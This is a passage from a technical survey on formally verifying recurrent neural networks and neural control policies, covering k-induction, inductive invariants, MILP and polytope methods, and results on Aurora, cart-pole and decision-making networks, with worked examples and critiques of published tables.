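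The step query resembles an unrolled network, but its memory can start at any value instead of 0, and the number of copies depends only on k instead of growing with the horizon. With 16 hidden neurons and a horizon of 100, unrolling produces 1,600 ReLUs, while three-step induction needs a base query with 48 and a step query with 64. If the step query has no upper limit on t, the proof also covers every step after the horizon.

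As k grows, though, the check quickly becomes harder than the one-step version. Going from 16 ReLUs to 64 multiplies the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons by 2^48. The free starting state adds to the difficulty. A verifier can often determine in advance whether a ReLU is active if its inputs have a narrow range, but here the range may be wide. Gurfinkel and Ivrii note in *K-Induction without Unrolling* that the method remains limited in practice to properties that can be proved with a small k.

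At the other extreme, when k equals the horizon, the base case already covers every step, and k-induction is the same as unrolling.

How large k has to be depends partly on how long the state can hide a problem. Jovanović and Dutertre (2016), in *Property-Directed k-Induction*, give an example that resembles a recurrent neuron with a delayed input:

x' = 0.6x + 0.4y, with y' any number between −1 and 1.

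Both x and y start at 0, and the property is |x| < 1. One-step induction fails because its induction step assumes only that |x| < 1, so y can have any value at the start of that step, such as 100. After one step, y must lie between −1 and 1, so induction with k = 2 proves the property. If y passed through another memory value before reaching x, the proof would need k = 3.

The circuits that Sheeran and colleagues checked show a similar pattern. Simple counters needed only ordinary induction. For an 11-bit counter with one pipeline stage delaying its output, the proof had to assume three safe states and took 46 seconds. With two stages it had to assume seven and took 283 seconds, and with three it had to assume eleven and took 526 seconds. Sheeran and colleagues thought the running times were partly due to how they had expressed the property.

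### The two-layer accumulator

The earlier example with two recurrent layers shows what k-induction can add to a linear bound. The first neuron adds up the inputs, and the second adds up the first neuron's values. Jacoby and colleagues propose the bounds m_1 ≤ 3(t−1) and m_2 ≤ 9(t−1) to prove that the output stays below 60 for five steps.

The second bound is true up to the horizon, but it fails the one-step check at step 4. The smallest slope that passes the check gives a bound too loose to prove the property.

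To find out how much history the proof needs, we can follow the violation backwards. If the second memory value exceeds its limit of 36 at step 5, and the first neuron contributed at most 12, the second memory value must have exceeded 24 at step 4. The same reasoning gives the earlier steps:

| Time step | Second memory value must exceed | Bound 9(t−1) | Does the bound allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
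| 4 | 24 | 27 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | No |

Two-step induction fails because it goes back only to step 3, where the memory values can be 6 and 18. Two inputs of 3 then lead first to 9 and 27, which is allowed, and then to 12 and 39, which violates the bound. Three-step induction goes back to step 2, where no allowed starting values lead to a violation. The other cases pass easily. In the base case, the second memory value is at most 0, 3 and 9 at steps 1, 2 and 3, and in a run that starts at step 1, it is at most 18 at step 4. So the bound holds up to step 5, and the property check then limits the output to 51.

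The slope of 9 is also the smallest that three-step induction can prove here. Other values of k have their own smallest slopes:

| k | Smallest slope for the second neuron | Output allowed at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 57 |
| 3 | 9 | 51 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 45 |

Two-step induction can therefore prove that the output stays below 60 by using a slope of 10.5, though it can't prove a slope of 9. With k = 4, the run begins at step 1, where the bounds allow only memory values of 0, so the result is exact. In such a short example, this saves little over unrolling, which needs five copies.

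The three-step query must also limit t to at most 2, so that its last state is from step 5 or earlier. The bound still holds at step 6, where the second memory value can be exactly 45, but proving this takes k = 5, which again means starting from step 1. The bound is false at step 7, where the memory value can reach 63 and the limit is 54. A quadratic bound would fit this neuron better.

### When no k is enough

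Consider a neuron without inputs:

h' = ReLU(1.1h), with h = 0 at the start.

The property h ≤ 1 is true because h stays at 0 forever, but k-induction can't prove it for any k. The verifier can start from h = 1/1.1^(k−1). Each step multiplies h by 1.1, so the kth value is exactly 1, which is still safe, and the next is 1.1, which is not. Increasing k only moves the starting value closer to 0, from about 0.42 for k = 10 to about 0.00008 for k = 100.

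One-step induction proves the invariant h ≤ 0, because ReLU(1.1h) is 0 whenever h ≤ 0. This invariant implies h ≤ 1.

Unlike in the earlier examples, the effect of an unreachable starting state grows in this neuron, so a tiny error at the start becomes a violation later. When the effect fades, assuming enough safe steps makes it too small to cause a violation. For a linear network with bounded inputs and spectral radius below 1, there is always a k for which k-induction proves a constant bound on each value.

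Xie and Alanwar's network with two values and no ReLU is a case in point. No constant bound passes the one-step check, because one step can multiply a bound on each value by 1.2. But over two steps some of the weights cancel. The square of the recurrent matrix has rows (0, 0.72) and (−0.72, 0), so two steps multiply the bound by only 0.72. If each input changes each value by at most u, a constant bound β passes the two-step check when

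0.72β + 1.2u + u ≤ β,

which gives β ≈ 7.9u. Within the linked copies, the verifier keeps track of how the two values are related.

k-induction and extra invariants therefore help with different problems. Extra steps remove states that have no long safe history, and they spare us the search for a condition that describes those states. An extra invariant removes states that have arbitrarily long safe histories, which extra steps never will. The two also work together: if the known invariants exclude more starting states, a smaller k may be enough. In the accumulator, for example, the verifier needs the bound on the first neuron before it can prove anything about the second.

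### Requiring distinct states

Plain k-induction can also fail to prove that a finite system is safe. Suppose a system starts in a safe state A and stays there. Another safe state, B, can lead to itself or to an unsafe state C. The system is safe because it never reaches B. However, the sequence B, B, …, B, C can start with any number of safe states, so the step case fails for every k.

Sheeran and colleagues fixed this by requiring all the states in the step case to be different. The proof remains sound because, if an unsafe state is reachable, a shortest run to it never visits the same state twice. Cutting out the part between the two visits would make the run shorter. So it is enough to rule out runs without repetition. In the example, the only such run from a safe state to C is B, C, so the proof succeeds with k = 2.

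With this requirement, k-induction is *complete* for finite systems, so it can prove every true safety property with a large enough k. A system with N safe states has no run of N+1 different safe states, so the step case must hold by k = N+1. That number can be enormous, but the k needed is often small. Sheeran and colleagues verified a 1,000-bit counter that visits 2,000 of its 2^1000 possible states. The proof took 44 seconds and assumed only three consecutive safe states.

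Requiring the states to differ adds a constraint for every pair, so a step query with k+1 states needs k(k+1)/2 constraints, or 55 for k = 10. Gurfinkel and Ivrii avoid these constraints by searching backwards one step at a time and excluding each state already on the path. Their method also needs only one copy of the transition relation.

None of this gives completeness for an RNN with real-valued memory. There are infinitely many hidden states between 0 and 1, and the run that defeats the proof for h' = ReLU(1.1h) never repeats one. Including time in the state makes the requirement empty, because t increases at every step and no two states can be equal. (With a finite horizon, the method is still complete in a trivial sense, since k can always be raised to T.)

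The full algorithm of Sheeran and colleagues has a second test, which stops the algorithm if no run from an initial state can reach k+1 different states, because the base case has then covered every reachable state. This test does prove the property of ReLU(1.1h), since 0 can only be followed by 0. But it rarely helps with a network that receives inputs. If we add a second neuron, g' = ReLU(g + x), the network can keep entering new states forever, and neither test succeeds.

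A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so its networks are, strictly speaking, finite systems. This helps little here, because with ordinary 32-bit numbers a run of the first neuron can pass through about a thousand different safe values before it exceeds 1.

### How large a one-step invariant has to be

Any k-induction proof can in principle be turned into a one-step proof. If k-induction proves P with k steps, the one-step proof can use the condition "no run from this state reaches an unsafe state within k−1 steps". The base case guarantees that this condition holds at the start. Every step also preserves it. If a state satisfies the condition, that state and the next k−1 states on any run are safe, so by the step case the state after them is safe too.

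V K, Vizel and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolating Strong Induction*, illustrate the relationship with a counter that goes up to 64 and then returns to 0. The property c < 66 fails the one-step check because 65 leads to 66. It passes with k = 2 because no value leads to 65. The equivalent one-step invariant is c < 66 and c ≠ 65. A weaker property can need more steps. For c < 70, the run 65, 66, 67, 68, 69 is safe and leads to 70, so k must be 6, whereas the stronger property c < 65 passes ordinary induction.

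For the accumulator, the same construction produces two extra conditions:

- m_1 + m_2 ≤ 9t − 3 up to step 4;
- 2m_1 + m_2 ≤ 9t up to step 3.

One-step induction proves the slope of 9 up to the horizon when these are added to the two original bounds. The added bounds are linear, so a feed-forward verifier can check them, but the usual template can't express them because each one involves both neurons. If the template allows only one slope per neuron, k-induction can prove properties that one-step induction can't, such as "output below 60".

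Something similar happens in more general settings. The one-step condition contains a "for all" because it covers every possible run from a state. This can be written out in full for a finite system, but the language available for an infinite system may not be able to express it. *Advanced Symbolic Analysis Tools for Fault-Tolerant Integrated Distributed Systems* (Dutertre, Jovanovic and Navas, 2018) reports that, for some classes of systems, k-induction proves properties that one-step induction doesn't.

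Writing the condition out in full can also make it very long. In *Strong Induction in Hardware Model Checking*, V K (2019) constructs a family of circuits that shows how much longer it can get. Each circuit has a bit a and n other bits. At the start, a is 1 and an odd number of the other bits are 1. Once that number is odd, it stays odd. If a is 1, it stays 1 at the next step exactly when the number of other bits that are 1 at that step is odd. The property is that a is always 1.

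With k = 2, induction proves the property without a stronger invariant. If a is 1 in two states in a row, the second must have an odd number of 1s. The third then has an odd number too, so a is 1 again. A one-step invariant must include the condition that the number is odd. Written as a list of clauses joined by "and", the standard form for such formulas, this condition takes 2^(n−1) clauses, or 524,288 for n = 20.

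The short invariant isn't much easier to check, though. V K estimates that in resolution, the usual proof system for such formulas, both proofs have a length of order 2^n. The advantage is that there is less to guess. The gap in size between the two invariants also depends on the form of the formula, since a small circuit can compute whether an odd number of bits are 1. Such a gap seems to be unusual, as V K and colleagues say that the two kinds of invariant tend to have similar sizes in practice.

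### Choosing k and the invariant together

Sheeran and colleagues found that trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on wastes time when a property needs a large k, because the failed attempts took much longer than the final successful one. They recommend starting from a higher value. For circuits, the length of the longest chain of delay elements is usually a lower bound on the k needed.

Newer tools for circuits and programs search for k and the extra conditions at the same time. Gurfinkel and Ivrii build k-induction into IC3, a hardware-checking algorithm. As Bradley describes it, IC3 strengthens a property by excluding bad states one group at a time. V K and colleagues criticise Gurfinkel and Ivrii's use of a fixed k and choose it anew at each stage. For the counter with the property c < 66, their tool finds after two rounds that k = 2 works and then derives the one-step invariant. Methods that search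 only for one-step invariants may need 64 rounds.

Jovanović and Dutertre measured how much the extra steps contribute by running their tool with and without them. On 1,068 verification problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, it solved 987 when k was unrestricted and 979 when k was fixed at 1. Which version did better varied between groups of problems. In a group of five, the unrestricted version solved all five and the one-step version only one, but in a group of 99, the one-step version solved 74 and the unrestricted version 71. Dutertre and colleagues advise a small k when a single step is already complicated, and a larger one when simple one-step invariants don't exist. An RNN can have both problems, because each step contains many ReLUs and the neurons depend on one another.

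## Controllers that run without end: what has been proved

A controller repeatedly measures its environment and acts on it, so each action affects the next measurement. Small errors can therefore build up over many steps, even if the controller's neural network has no memory, and many controllers run indefinitely. Proving properties of such a system involves the same problem as proving properties of an RNN, and induction applies in the same way once the state includes the environment.

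The rest of the state depends on the controller's network, which researchers call its *policy*. Some policies are feed-forward networks that read the last few observations, and others are recurrent networks with a hidden state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools for policies that learned from rewards. Most of these tools check one decision at a time. Three cover several steps, but the survey lists none of them as supporting recurrent networks. According to the survey, multi-step verification also has no standard benchmarks.

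### Policies that read a window of observations

Amir and colleagues built a tool called whiRL 2.0 and tested it on Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten decisions: how quickly the delay is changing, the ratio of the delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of the sending rate to the rate at which data arrives. The network has 48 hidden ReLU neurons and one output, which raises the sending rate when positive and lowers it when negative.

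The state is the window of ten observations. At each step the oldest observation drops out and a new one enters, so consecutive windows share nine observations. A query about k consecutive windows therefore involves 9 + k different observations, not 10k.

One of the properties is a liveness property: if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The tool asks:

```
Are there states x_1, ..., x_k such that
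    x_(i+1) can follow x_i       for i = 1, ..., k-1
    and the good event is absent from x_i   for i = 1, ..., k ?
```

If the answer is UNSAT, the good event happens at least once in any k consecutive steps, so in an endless run it keeps happening. The first state can be any state, so the proof needs no base case. (Here k is the number of copies of the network, whereas the safety queries in the previous section had k+1.)

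This is stronger than the liveness property, because it sets a deadline. The query can't prove a liveness property that has no deadline. Suppose x' = ReLU(x − 1), x can start at any nonnegative value, and the good event is x = 0. Every run reaches 0, but a run that starts at x = k first goes through k states without the good event, so the query is SAT for every k.

The constraint that consecutive windows overlap is essential. Earlier work found that Aurora can lower its rate after a window of ten observations of excellent conditions. Without the constraint, the verifier could use that window k times, and the query would be SAT for every k. The constraint lets a window follow itself only if all ten of its observations are identical.

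whiRL 2.0 alternates between this kind of query and a search for real violations within k steps of an initial state. If neither gives an answer, it increases k by 1 and tries again, up to a time limit. Its predecessor had only the search for violations, so it could refute properties of long runs but not prove them.

For Aurora, the tool proved two liveness properties:

- **Excellent conditions.** The delay is steady and close to its minimum, and data arrives as fast as Aurora sends it. The proof took a few seconds with k = 2, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions.
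- **Poor conditions.** Aurora sends data at least twice as fast as it arrives. The proof took about 4.5 hours with k = 5, so Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions.

The formal definition of poor conditions has the same limits on delay as the definition of excellent conditions, so it describes a network that loses a lot of data but delivers the rest quickly. This can happen when the network's buffers are small. The proof doesn't cover congestion that shows up as a long delay.

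In both proofs, the verifier can choose any statistics within the stated limits at every step, whatever Aurora has just done, so neither proof relies on a model of the internet. The results therefore hold for any network whose statistics stay within those limits. They don't cover what happens once conditions change, and raising the sending rate can itself end a period of excellent conditions.

The second policy, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video. Amir and colleagues wanted to show that it lowers the resolution when downloads are slow and the viewer has little video stored. The earlier tool had neither proved this nor found a counterexample. whiRL 2.0 proved it with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, under several assumptions. Each piece lasts 4 seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so the viewer watches video at least as fast as it arrives. The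 queries go through the possible download times in steps of 0.1 seconds, and all eight recorded times within a query are equal, so the proof does not cover a history with one download of 5 seconds and another of 12. The proved property is also weaker than "lowers the resolution", since it only requires some lower resolution to score above the highest one.

### Searching for a threshold

Since Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on how large the cut can be. They used a binary search, similar to the search for a slope. At each step, the verifier checks whether the output can be at or below a trial value. The search finds, to within a chosen precision, a value that the output always stays above.

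They call this limit an invariant, but the query covers only one decision. The limit applies at every step because the verifier checked every window that satisfies the conditions, so the proof doesn't need induction.

A second search keeps the delay low and varies the ratio of sending rate to arrival rate. Given an upper limit P on this ratio, it looks for the smallest L such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios lie between L and P. Amir and colleagues ran it on several copies of Aurora that had trained on the same data and earned similar rewards, and found that the copies had learned different rules. Some failed to lower the rate only when the highest ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. For others, the actual size of the ratios mattered.

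The third policy, DeepRM, assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. It should wait when no resources are free, but the earlier tool had found cases where it doesn't. To find out how common such cases are, Amir and colleagues let the inputs for resource use take any value between 0 and 1. Within a few seconds, the verifier proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM scores starting the second job higher than waiting. With such a queue, it therefore never chooses to wait, even when no resources are free.

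Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, extend the threshold search to properties with several adjustable numbers. They use a binary search for one number and step through values of the others. Their system then adjusts the rewards according to the gap between the desired property and what the verifier can prove, and continues training until every property has a proof. For example, if the output should be above 0 for every positive input, and the verifier can first prove only that it is above −5 and later that it is above −2, the policy is getting closer to the goal.

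### From windows to hidden states

Aurora's first window is completely replaced after ten steps, so letting the verifier choose any starting window does little harm, especially since any window within the limits could really have occurred. A hidden state has no fixed number of steps after which its starting value stops mattering. In the neuron h' = ReLU(1.1h) from the previous section, a wrong starting value affects every later step, and no choice of k removes this effect.

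For policies with a hidden state, the first advances covered a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues had unrolled the network in 2019. Hosseini and Lomuscio instead encode each layer's possible hidden values directly as MILP constraints on its values one step earlier, which is still exact but needs fewer variables. Hosseini and colleagues first compute quick bounds on every neuron. These bounds often show whether a ReLU is active, so the MILP solver handles only the remaining cases.

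They compared the three methods on a simulated moon lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The table gives the time in seconds to check whether the lander's tilt is below π/30 (6 degrees) after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct MILP (2023) | MILP with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | Over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

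Hosseini and colleagues say their method is about an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method for the longer queries. But from the fourth step on, they measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 4 times across all three tilt limits. The 2023 encoding had already produced most of the improvement over unrolling.

A small example in the 2025 paper shows what the quick bounds miss. Two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

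y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), z' = ReLU(z + y_1 − y_2), with z = 0 at the start.

Since y_1 is never larger than y_2, z stays at 0. But bounding y_1 and y_2 separately allows y_1 = 1 together with y_2 = 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. The MILP solver avoids this error by handling the neurons together, but its problem grows with each extra step. One-step induction also works here, because the condition z ≤ 0 passes the step check, which proves that z is 0 at every step.

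Hosseini and Lomuscio also gave a method that covers unlimited time. To show that the environment always stays in a set C, they compute every action the policy could take while it observes states in C, then check whether any of these actions can take the environment out of C. This is one-step induction with C as the invariant. Their three-page paper reports no experiments.

If read literally, this check pairs every state with every action, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose a position p lies between −1 and 1, the policy outputs a = −p/2, and the next position is p + a. The next position is then p/2, so p can't leave the interval. But the actions range from −0.5 to 0.5, and pairing p = 1 with a = 0.5 gives 1.5, which is outside the interval. The check fails because it ignores how the action depends on the position. The 2025 method keeps this dependence by treating the environment and the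 hidden state as one combined state.

### Two searches for an invariant

To prove that a property always holds, Hosseini and colleagues run two searches side by side. Let I_t be the set of states the system can occupy t steps after an initial state, and M_t the set it can occupy t steps after any state, whether or not it is an initial state.

The first search grows the set of reachable states. If I_t contains an unsafe state, the property is false. If every state in I_t is already in one of I_0, …, I_(t−1), no later step can add a new state. The union of these sets is then the smallest invariant.

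The second search begins with the whole state space, M_0. Each step maps this space into itself, so M_1 lies inside M_0, M_2 inside M_1, and so on. If some M_t contains only safe states, every run is safe from step t onwards, and the first search has already checked the earlier steps.

The second search is a k-induction step without the assumption that the earlier states are safe. Checking M_k tests only the state after k steps from an arbitrary start. Any property that the second search proves at depth k therefore has a k-induction proof with the same k, but the reverse isn't true.

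The table compares the methods on three single neurons. Each neuron starts at h = 0 and takes inputs between −3 and 3. The entries give the number of steps needed.

| Neuron | Property | Growing from the start | Shrinking from all states | k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h' = ReLU(1.1h) | h ≤ 1 | 1 | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| h' = ReLU(0.5h + x) | h ≤ 7 | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | 1 |
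| h' = min(10, ReLU(h + x)) | h ≤ 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron stays at 0, so the growing set stops expanding immediately. For the second neuron, the largest reachable value goes through 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6 without reaching it, so every step adds new states. The shrinking search fails on this neuron because h can start at any size. If we knew that h was at most 100, the upper limit would fall to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, and drop below 7 after seven steps. But the limit of 100 would need its own proof, because the shrinking search is valid only if M_0 includes every state the system can reach. A bound on the hidden neurons from the earlier sections could provide that proof.

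Neither search is guaranteed to succeed, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable. Each step also adds another copy of the policy and its environment to the MILP, so the searches are practical only if they finish within a few steps.

### The cart-pole results

Hosseini and colleagues tested the two searches on a standard control task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The policy receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so it has to infer those from earlier observations. The property is that the pole's angle never exceeds a given limit and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre. As printed, the angle condition limits the lean in only one direction. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. Each query had a maximum depth of 9 and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

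| Recurrent layers | π/40 (4.5°) | π/30 (6°) | π/20 (9°) | π/10 (18°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 | False; depth 2; 2.7 s | False; depth 1; 2.3 s | False; depth 1; 2.0 s | False; depth 1; 2.3 s |
| One of 32 | Proved by growing; depth 3; 41.3 s | Time limit; depth 9 | Stopped at depth 8; 7,571.2 s | Time limit; depth 9 |
| Two of 16 | Proved by shrinking; depth 1; 9.8 s | Proved by shrinking; depth 1; 5.3 s | Proved by shrinking; depth 1; 9.3 s | Proved by growing; depth 2; 11.7 s |

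Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the two-layer policy keeps the pole balanced forever. They present these as the first such results for unlimited time. The policies are wider than the speaker-recognition networks, which had at most eight memory values per layer.

However, several entries are inconsistent with the algorithm. A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 18, so the first proof for the 32-unit policy also covers the other three columns. The growing set doesn't depend on the angle limit, so if it stops growing at depth 3 in one column, it should do so in all four. But two of the other queries ran out of time at depth 9, and the third stopped at depth 8 without the mark for either kind of invariant. The algorithm otherwise stops before depth 9 only if it finds a violation, which would contradict the proof for 4.5 degrees.

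The proofs by shrinking are also hard to explain. The cart's position can be anywhere between −4.8 and 4.8, and a stationary cart at 4.8 can't get to within 1 unit of the centre in a single step, so M_1 should contain unsafe states. The proofs are even harder to explain if the algorithm is taken as printed, because at depth 1 it checks M_0, the whole state space, although the accompanying text has M_t instead. If the shrinking search succeeds for 4.5 degrees, it should also succeed at depth 1 for 18 degrees, but there the table reports a proof by growing at depth 2.

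The implementation may have used a smaller state space, or different approximations for different queries, and either would change what the proofs cover. The refutations are also puzzling, because a pole that starts upright would have to lean more than 18 degrees after one step, which requires a long time step or a high starting speed.

The results also concern a simplified cart. The real equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise linear functions so that an MILP solver could handle them. They note that such an approximation can be as precise as desired. But over unlimited time, even a tiny error can matter. Suppose a system multiplies x by 1.001 at every step, and its approximation multiplies x by 1. Starting from x = 0.5, the approximate system stays at 0.5 forever, while the real one passes 1 at step 694.

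A proof carries over to the real system if the approximation includes every real next state, for example by adding an error margin. It also carries over if the invariant has enough slack to absorb the approximation error. If x' = 0.9x and the invariant is |x| ≤ 1, then |x'| is at most 0.9, so the invariant still holds with an error of up to 0.1 per step. The growing search stops as soon as it finds no new states, so it doesn't check for this slack. A refutation is easier to check, since one can run the policy on the original equations.

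### Certificates and estimates

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to each state. The number is at least 0 at the start and below 0 in every unsafe state, and no step takes it from at least 0 to below 0. The states with a value of at least 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. For a complicated system, the barrier function may itself be a neural network trained on data. Marzari and colleagues point out that this only moves the verification problem, because the second network must then be verified.

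For policies with a hidden state, Marzari and Marchesini used statistical estimates instead of proof in 2026. Their method, RNN-ProVe, collects the hidden states that occur during training and trains a classifier to recognise them. It then generates random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts for a given situation, and counts how often the policy makes an unwanted decision.

The tests used robots that move around a grid and have to avoid obstacles. Their policies use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that controls how much of its old state it keeps. The table gives the share of hidden states that lead to an unwanted decision, estimated from a million random states. The last column instead comes from a much slower method, which uses the same kind of filter but calculates the share without sampling.

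| Grid | Hidden units | All random states | Accepted states only | Slower calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.43% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | No result in 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the random states, and the share of unwanted decisions fell from 24% to 1.4%. This suggests that a verifier with only loose bounds on each unit would raise many false alarms. It would need an invariant that excludes most of these combinations of unit values. The classifier can't serve as that invariant unless someone proves that every step from an accepted state leads to another accepted state.

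RNN-ProVe takes a fraction of a second once the classifier is ready, and it also handled pairs of cooperating robots with up to 32 hidden units each. But its estimates depend on how well the training runs cover the hidden states that can occur. They also have a margin of error, which for the largest grid is 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. An estimate of 0.79% could therefore mean that the policy never makes the unwanted decision, or that it does so in more than 3% of the feasible hidden states.

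## Bounds of other shapes, and networks with gates

A linear bound on each neuron can be too loose because the neuron's real limit doesn't follow a straight line, or because the bound ignores how the neurons' values are related. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear templates mainly because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints directly, and their results led them to call for more expressive invariants. A richer template can remove either kind of looseness, but it has more coefficients to find and sometimes produces constraints that the verifier doesn't support.

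### Bounds that curve or bend

In the two-layer accumulator, the first neuron adds up inputs of at most 3 and the second adds up the first neuron's values. No fixed slope works for the second neuron at every step, but this bound does:

m_2 ≤ 3t(t−1)/2

The bound 3t(t−1)/2 on the second neuron's memory value equals 0 at step 1. The first neuron's new value is at most 3t, so the second neuron's new value is at most 3t(t−1)/2 + 3t = 3t(t+1)/2, which is the bound for step t+1. The step check therefore passes for every t. At step 5 the bound allows a memory value of 30 and an output of 45, the largest output the network can produce. The best straight line that passes the one-step check allows an output of 63.

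The trouble is the term t(t−1), which multiplies an unknown by itself. A verifier for ReLU networks works with linear constraints and with the two cases of each ReLU, and it can't express such a product. There are several ways around this:

- **Fix the time step.** If each query covers a single value of t, the bound is just a number. The five-step proof then takes four step checks, but this approach can't cover unlimited time.
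- **Add a counter.** Let q start at 0 and increase by t at every step, so that q always equals t(t−1)/2. The bound becomes m_2 ≤ 3q, and the step check looks for h_2 > 3(q + t). Everything is now linear, and the query is UNSAT for all t ≥ 1 and q ≥ 0. The property check also needs the fact that q ≤ 10 up to step 5.
- **Use a line with a bend.** The bound 6(t−1) + 6·ReLU(t−3) has slope 6 up to step 3 and slope 12 afterwards. It passes the one-step check up to step 5 and limits the output to 51. Three-step induction needed four copies of the network to get the same limit from a straight line.

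The bend adds two ReLUs to the step check, one for the current bound and one for the next. A bound that flattens out is easier to check. For example, "at most the smaller of 3(t−1) and 6" is two linear constraints joined by "and".

With enough bends, the bound can have a different value at every step. Interval bound propagation, which carries an interval for each neuron forward one step at a time, then gives the smallest values that pass the step check. For the neuron h = ReLU(1.1m + x), it gives an exact limit of 55.6 at step 11, where no linear bound passes the check.

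Even with a better curve, the bounds for the two-neuron network are loose. Its update is a' = ReLU(a + b − x) and b' = ReLU(−a + b + x). The tightest separate bounds are 3(t−1) for b and, again, 3t(t−1)/2 for a. They allow a to reach 630 at step 20, about half of the 1,200 that the linear bounds allowed, but the real maximum is 66. The remaining gap comes from treating a and b separately.

### Bounds on sums and differences

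Separate bounds caused a false alarm for the pair of neurons in which one adds the input to its memory value and the other subtracts it. The false alarm disappears if the invariant also includes

m_1 + m_2 ≤ 3(t−1).

Every step preserves this bound because the total grows by at most 3. If both new hidden values are positive, the input cancels out and the total stays the same. If one is 0, the other is at most its memory value plus 3.

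The query is whether both hidden values can be at least 3 at step 2. The memory values now add up to at most 3. If both hidden values are positive, their sum equals that of the memory values, so the smaller one is at most 1.5 and they can't both be at least 3. The limit of 1.5 is exact for the real network.

A feed-forward verifier accepts such constraints without modification, so the difficulty is in choosing them. Each pair of neurons has four possible bounds, one for each combination of signs in ±m_i ± m_j. A layer with eight memory values therefore has 112 possible bounds, and a layer with 128 has 32,512. Each bound needs its own coefficients and check, and a useful condition may involve three or more neurons.

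### Polytopes that contain their own image

A *polytope* is a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities, so it can relate all the neurons at once. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues used polytopes as invariants for networks that neuroscientists use to model decision-making.

In the task, dots move on a screen in random directions, and the subject reports whether they drift left or right on average. The network has seven hidden neurons and runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while it receives noisy evidence about the direction, and 50 to respond. The network has chosen a direction if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5. The inputs are constant during the first ten steps, so the state after them can be computed directly.

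From there, the method carries the exact set of reachable states forward as a collection of polytopes. The polytopes split at uncertain ReLUs, as star sets do, so the collection can grow exponentially. To avoid following every piece to the end, the method tries to enlarge a polytope P into an invariant:

1. Compute the image of P, which is the set of states that one step can lead to from P.
2. If the image lies inside P, stop. P is an invariant, and no run that enters it can leave while the inputs stay within the same limits.
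3. Otherwise, push the faces of P outwards until P contains the image, and return to the first step.
4. If P grows so large that it might include unsafe states, give up and try again with the exact image of the original polytope.

Pushing the faces outwards takes little computation, but it adds no faces in new directions except the sides of a surrounding box. For example, if P has no face that limits b − a, the enlarged polytope won't have one either.

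The process may also never end. For h = ReLU(0.5m + x), starting from 0, the upper limit keeps approaching 6 without reaching it, as in the growing search of the previous section. Starting from the interval from 0 to 7 succeeds immediately, because the upper limit of its image is 6.5. Widening, a standard technique, guarantees that the process ends, but Zhang and colleagues considered it too imprecise.

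They first checked whether the network chooses correctly when all the evidence points the same way and its strength stays within a given range. They tested 30 ranges with a limit of 100 minutes each. Interval arithmetic alone settled 19. The table shows how many of the other 11 each method settled. Tran and colleagues later used the star-set representation on the speaker-recognition networks.

| Evidence | Exact polytopes | Merging polytopes, splitting if needed | Polytopes with invariants | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
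|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (8 ranges) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Negative (3 ranges) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

For positive evidence, the main difficulty was the number of polytopes, and invariants helped because the method could stop following any polytope inside an invariant. For negative evidence, the main difficulty was the number of faces, which reached 100,000 within 15 steps. Star sets don't list their faces, and they settled these ranges in half a second each. But checking whether one star set lies inside another means converting them back to ordinary polytopes, so star sets don't combine easily with this search for invariants.

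A second property was harder. It says that one strong piece of evidence in the opposite direction doesn't change the choice. This interests neuroscientists because some theories hold that a single spike can trigger a decision, while others hold that the brain adds up all the evidence. Out of 48 cases, the invariant method settled 23 and exact star sets settled 29. The invariant method averaged 804 seconds on the cases it settled, compared with 30 seconds for star sets. (The paper also states that each method settled four cases that the other didn't, which is impossible with these totals.)

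### A steady interval for each channel

Separate intervals work much better for some network designs than for others. Xie and Alanwar studied models in which each hidden value, or *channel*, follows the rule

h ← a·h + u.

The number a, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the share of the old value that the channel keeps, and u is what it adds. Both may depend on the input, but neither depends on the hidden state. This description fits Mamba, an architecture for language models and other long sequences; S4D with real-valued decay, a related design in which a is fixed; and minGRU, a simplified GRU. Unlike in the ReLU layers above, a channel's new value does not depend on the old values of other channels in the same layer.

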